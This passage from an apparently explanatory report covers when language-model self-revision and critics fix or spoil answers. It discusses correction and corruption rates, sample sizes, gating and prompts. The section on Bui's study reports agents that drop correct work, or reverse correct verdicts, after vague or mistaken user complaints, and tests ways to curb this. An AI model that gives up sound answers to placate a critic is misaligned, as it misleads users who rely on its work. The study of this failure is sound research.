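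They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work, basing 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. Before this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. On the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently rejected just 1% of correct proofs, nearly half of them would fail at least one of the 64 checks, so the critic must have raised very few false alarms on the proofs that passed.

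Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its proof.

Research-level proofs are harder to judge. For *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model had accepted and agreed with it in 67–83% of cases, depending on which model wrote the proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a stricter critic that caught all 10 invalid proofs in its test but rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones, so f was 27%. It rejected one of those three because it applied a definition literally where the human expert had assumed a usual convention. With so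 few invalid proofs, a critic that misses one in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia also writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it solved four open problems from a collection of 700 posed by Paul Erdős. In another test, on ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research, most assessors accepted its proofs for six of them.

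A proof checker avoids the problem of judging ordinary language. Lean, the most widely used in this work, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a model writes a Lean proof, and a separate final check rejects it if Lean reports an error or the proof contains a placeholder for a missing step. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote a proof in ordinary language and Claude translated it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs.

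When s is 1, the ceiling on accuracy from repeated sampling is 100%, so a system can keep trying as long as its budget allows. But Lean checks only the formal version of a problem, so someone still has to confirm that this version matches the original.

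## How can a developer tell whether to revise?

A developer can run the revision step on a sample of tasks, score every answer before and after, and check whether revision fixes clearly more answers than it breaks. For an accurate model, the sample needs hundreds of tasks, because breaking even a very small share of the correct answers is enough to cancel the gains. The result applies only to the model, prompt and mix of tasks tested.

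### Counting the changes

1. Fix the model, the revision prompt, the settings and everything the model will see when it revises. Choose a rule for success.
2. Draw tasks of the kind and difficulty that the system will face.
3. Score the first and the revised answer to each task by the same rule.
4. Count the answers that stayed right, stayed wrong, went from wrong to right and went from right to wrong.
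5. Calculate c and γ, with a margin of error for each, and check whether c/γ exceeds p/(1 − p).

Reitich points out that the tasks don't need a unique right answer. Answers can be scored by whether they pass a set of tests or satisfy a fixed constraint, as long as both scores measure the same thing.

In the hundred-answer example, revision repaired 6 of 20 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 80 right ones, so c/γ is 8. Because there were so few changes, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 12% to 54% for c and from 0.8% to 10.6% for γ. At the unfavourable ends, the ratio would be about 1.1, below the 4 needed for revision to help.

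McNemar's test is a more direct check because it counts only the answers whose scores changed. If revision were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur 51% of the time. With ten times as many tasks and the same rates, the split would be 60 to 30, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A developer needs about 800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like this one.

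### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and revision repairs 30% of its errors. Revision breaks even if it spoils 1.6% of the right answers (γ = 0.3 × 0.05/0.95). If the developer tests n right answers and revision spoils none of them, the true rate could still be above 1.6%. The chance of seeing no damage at that rate is (1 − 0.016)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 190 right answers. If revision spoils one answer, the developer needs about 300 for the same confidence.

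| Initial accuracy | Break-even γ if c = 30% | Right answers needed, none spoiled | Right answers needed, one spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 7.5% | 39 | 62 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 89 | 141 |
| 95% | 1.6% | 189 | 299 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 988 | 1,564 |

A safe revision step will often fail this test. If its true corruption rate were 0.5%, less than a third of the break-even rate, it would still change at least one of 189 right answers to a wrong one 61% of the time.

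The table also treats c as known, but at 95% accuracy c is harder to measure than γ. A sample of 200 tasks contains about ten wrong answers. If revision repairs three of them, the true c could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and at 7% the break-even γ would be only about 0.35%. A developer can save some work by scoring a large batch of first answers, then revising all the wrong ones and only a random sample of the right ones. This works because c and γ describe separate groups, but p must still come from the whole batch.

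Small effects stay uncertain even in large samples. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell 1.1 points when it revised its answers to 3,270 BoolQ questions, and Zhang gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.1 points for the drop. The interval doesn't include variation between runs or prompts.

A developer needs far fewer questions to detect a large drop in accuracy. In the same study, Devstral-2's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4% to 30.5% after revision, and twenty questions would have been enough to notice the problem.

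### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before letting a critic interrupt an agent. They tried this with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. The critic rescued about 12% of failing runs and derailed about 56% of successful ones, so by their formula it should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so they predicted a gain.

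The 56% is based on very few successes. The published percentages, including the agent's 10.7% success rate, fit three runs of the same 50 tasks, with 16 successes, 9 of them derailed, and 134 failures, 16 of them rescued. These counts would also give the 4.7-point gain that the paper reports for the pilot. With 9 of 16 successes derailed, the true share could be anywhere between 30% and 80%. If rescues and derailments were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time by chance, and repeating the same tasks makes the evidence weaker still.

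The prediction was right about the direction. On the full set of 202 tasks, all four versions of the critic raised Qwen's success rate, the best from 5.8% to 8.6%. But undoing the agent's last step, which had gained 4.7 points in the pilot, gained at most 2.1. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for the best version. If that is uncorrected, like the values in its tables, correcting for the four versions raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as directional evidence.

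A 50-task pilot is large enough to detect a loss like MiniMax-M2.1's 26 points on HotPotQA, which would amount to about 13 of the 50 tasks, but it is too small to reliably distinguish a 3-point gain from a 3-point loss.

### Do measured rates carry over?

Correction and corruption rates can change greatly when two models swap roles. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing another model's worked solutions. Seeing Mistral's solutions lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, with 32 corrections and 114 corruptions. Seeing Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, with 263 corrections and 10 corruptions.

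For a fixed pair of models, a single pair of rates pooled across difficulty levels predicted accuracy well on an even mix of those levels, partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. It did not predict accuracy well on individual levels. On the worst one, the prediction was off by 14 points, and using separate rates for each level still left an error of 10 points.

The predictions were accurate enough to base a decision on when the effect was large. Rates from two samples correctly predicted that Mistral's solutions would harm Llama's performance at all five difficulty levels in a third sample. Not using Mistral's solutions avoided an average loss of 20 points.

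Finding useful groups is harder on ordinary questions, which don't come with a difficulty label. For GSM8K, Reitich tried six features of the problem text, including its length and how many numbers it contains. The number of sentences separated the problems best. Having Qwen 2.5 choose between two of Llama's answers helped on shorter problems and lowered accuracy on those with six or more sentences. But that loss was three answers out of 134, and Reitich chose sentence count after comparing all six features on the same data.

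Changing what the model sees can also change the correction and corruption rates, even if the task stays the same. In another test, Qwen chose among four of Llama's answers to each of 200 problems, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the list raised the correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. Qwen tended to pick whatever came first, so the original order had helped it keep right answers simply because they were listed first. After shuffling, five fewer final answers were correct, a difference that could be chance.

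Extra context was more clearly harmful. Llama revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When it also received material from Mistral that was meant to help, it broke 100. Reitich didn't test whether the same material helped repair the 603 programs that had failed. Llama would have had to repair at least 100 of those, or 17%, for revision to break even, compared with 5% without the material.

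Reitich's two-step test showed that rates for separate steps don't always predict the result of the whole chain either. A developer who chains several steps should therefore score the whole chain's result as well as each step.

### Prompts that protect right answers

The easiest way to reduce damage is to make keeping the first answer the default. One of Zhang's prompts tells the model to act as a verifier and keep its previous answer unless it can identify a concrete contradiction. The model must reply KEEP or CHANGE, and a program applies the decision. With this kind of rule, OLMo-3-7B kept 1,301 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers and ended with 533 right answers, the same number as before. Revision did no damage, but it also repaired nothing. Llama-3.1-8B chose to change its answer 731 times under a similar rule, so a default of keeping doesn't guarantee few changes.

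Liu and Meng had more success with the prompt that makes a model verify its answer before revising it. It stopped GPT-4o-mini from spoiling right answers and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. According to McNemar's test, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt made little difference to models that already spoiled few answers. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent damage, but real gains require a higher correction rate, which probably takes training. They also tested adaptive self-consistency, which stopped harmful revisions too, but asking the model for its confidence lowered the score by 3.8 points.

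Checking before solving may help in a different way. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, asked models to verify a candidate answer before writing their own. Even a random candidate led to better results than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with little extra computation. The model has not yet written an answer, so checking can't make it replace a correct one with a wrong one.

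Telling a model how readily to change its answer is less promising. Zhang compared five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, keeping each model's first answers the same. One was neutral, two urged the model to stay with its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger pressure to switch added more corruptions than corrections. The test covers only yes/no questions, most of which these models already answered correctly, and Zhang gives no margins of error for the comparison.

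### Gates that learn when to revise

A learned gate estimates from the first answer whether revision will help. Zhang trained gates on questions with known answers, using features such as the model's confidence, the length of its response and whether the answer was readable.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Learned gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
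| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The first row is the best case for gates. Revising everything lost 8.5 points, while the gate allowed 276 repairs and only 106 corruptions, for a gain of 5.2 points. In the last row, revising everything gained 27.6 points, and the gate eliminated that whole gain. The Llama result shows why a gate should be compared with both revising nothing and revising everything, because almost all of the gate's apparent 26-point gain came from revision itself.

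Across all the models, gates beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over never revising was half a point or less on each task. Zhang calls the results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions its developer hadn't used for tuning, so some of the small gains may not be real.

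A simpler gate acts only when the critic is confident enough. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for interrupting Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and the model's success rate was between 43% and 54%, below the 57% it reached on its own. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step did slightly better on HotPotQA than their standard threshold (53% against 51%), but on ALFWorld it turned a small gain from undoing steps into a loss.

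### When one mistake costs more than the other

The analysis so far gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and failing to fix a wrong one, but often they shouldn't count the same. For example, breaking a working payment system may be far worse than leaving a known bug in it for another day.

Suppose a spoiled answer costs λ times as much as a missed repair. (Zhang uses this letter too. It is unrelated to the λ of Chen and colleagues.) This multiplies D by λ in the precision condition, so revision is worth it when

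π > λD/(R + λD)

With R = 0.40 and D = 0.75, the critic's precision must be above 65% if spoiling a correct answer is as bad as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, 85% if it is three times as bad, and 95% if it is ten times as bad.

A developer can get the same answer directly from the counts, because revision is worthwhile if corrections outnumber corruptions by more than λ to 1. The hundred-answer example had 6 corrections and 3 corruptions, so revision is worthwhile as long as a corruption does less than twice as much harm as a missed correction. A larger λ also requires a larger sample. At 95% initial accuracy, c = 0.3 and λ = 3, the break-even γ is 0.53%, and ruling out harm takes about 570 initially right answers with none corrupted.

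Zhang adds a term for the cost of the extra computation, but tested only the case where λ is 1 and computation is free.

### Recording the evidence before the criticism

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, prices the two mistakes in a setting where the critic is a user. If a share q of complaints are mistaken, the expected cost per complaint is

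q × (cost of breaking good work) × D + (1 − q) × (cost of missing a defect) × (1 − R)

Here q is 1 − π, so comparing this cost with that of ignoring every complaint leads to the threshold above.

Bui's method aims to lower D without lowering R. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence in them. It then keeps well-supported work if the complaint is vague, and investigates if the complaint is specific. In one test, five Gemini models each received complaints about 20 finished reports and calculations. The complaints were mistaken for the 15 sound pieces of work and valid for the five flawed ones. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to the measured rates.

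| When the agent listed its claims | Sound work spoiled (D) | Flawed work repaired (R) | Precision needed, λ = 1 | Precision needed, λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 54.7% | 96% | 36% | 63% |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% | 32% | 59% |
| Before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% | 12% | 28% |

Timing appears to matter, since the same list helped little when the agent wrote it after the complaint. A second experiment suggests why. Agents judged whether code met each requirement, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Their confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, and they reversed 12.2% of their correct "met" verdicts. When they had a record made before the complaint and the rule for using it, they reversed one out of 6,130.

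It's less clear that the list is needed. In a separate comparison on the same 20 reports, telling the agents only to stand firm unless they received new evidence reduced the cases of spoiled sound work to 4 out of 75. The most stubborn prompt reduced them to one, and 97 of the 100 final reports passed. Standing firm does more harm when many objections are valid. Bui tested this on difficult exam questions with equal numbers of valid and mistaken hints. Averaging the rates of resisting mistaken hints and accepting valid ones, the list scored best or tied for best, but it beat the simple instruction to stand firm by only 0.2 to 3.0 points.

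The method can do serious harm when the first answer is usually wrong. On financial questions where over 70% of replies to four smaller models contained a correct hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's pass rate fell from 66% to 20% because the model kept its wrong guesses. Forbidding changes to any claim held with at least 75% confidence also did harm in code review. It cut the average of two rates, right verdicts kept and wrong verdicts corrected, to about 50%, no better than ignoring every complaint. All the tests used Gemini models, and the interactive ones used simulated users whose mistaken complaints were usually brief.

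### With no answer key

A developer without an answer key can have experts judge a sample. The experts need to see only the answers that revision changed, because unchanged answers can't affect the result. In the hundred-answer example, that means at most 19 pairs of answers. The experts should not know which answer in each pair came first. Their judgments give the net change in accuracy, but calculating c and γ separately also requires an estimate of p.

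Even without judging any answers, a developer can tell the most that accuracy could fall by measuring the share of answers that change. If revision changes 2% of answers, accuracy can't fall by more than 2 percentage points.

The corruption rate is easier to measure than the correction rate, because measuring it requires only work already known to be right, such as programs that have run reliably for years. The sample should be about as difficult as new tasks, or the estimate of γ will be too low. Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that models can be far better at noticing planted errors than natural ones, so planting errors in good work is a poor way to estimate how many natural errors a critic will catch.

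Some rules for deciding when to keep the original answer don't require an answer key. Samanta and colleagues, for example, return to the first answer when their self-correction loop ends unresolved. Bui also describes a check for agents that get no feedback. The agent writes a draft, lists the claims it depends on, re-examines the least certain one, and changes the draft only if it finds a concrete error. On 500 very hard exam questions, this raised four models' accuracy by 1.0 to 5.0 points, though only the largest gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

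A developer would still need some scored tasks to know whether such a check helps. On 30 coding tasks, Gemini 4.0 Argon passed 16 without the check and 22 with it, but it passed 21 when it simply reviewed its changes before submitting. On 64 command-line tasks, its pass rate fell from 45.3% to 32.8% with the check, a drop that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time.
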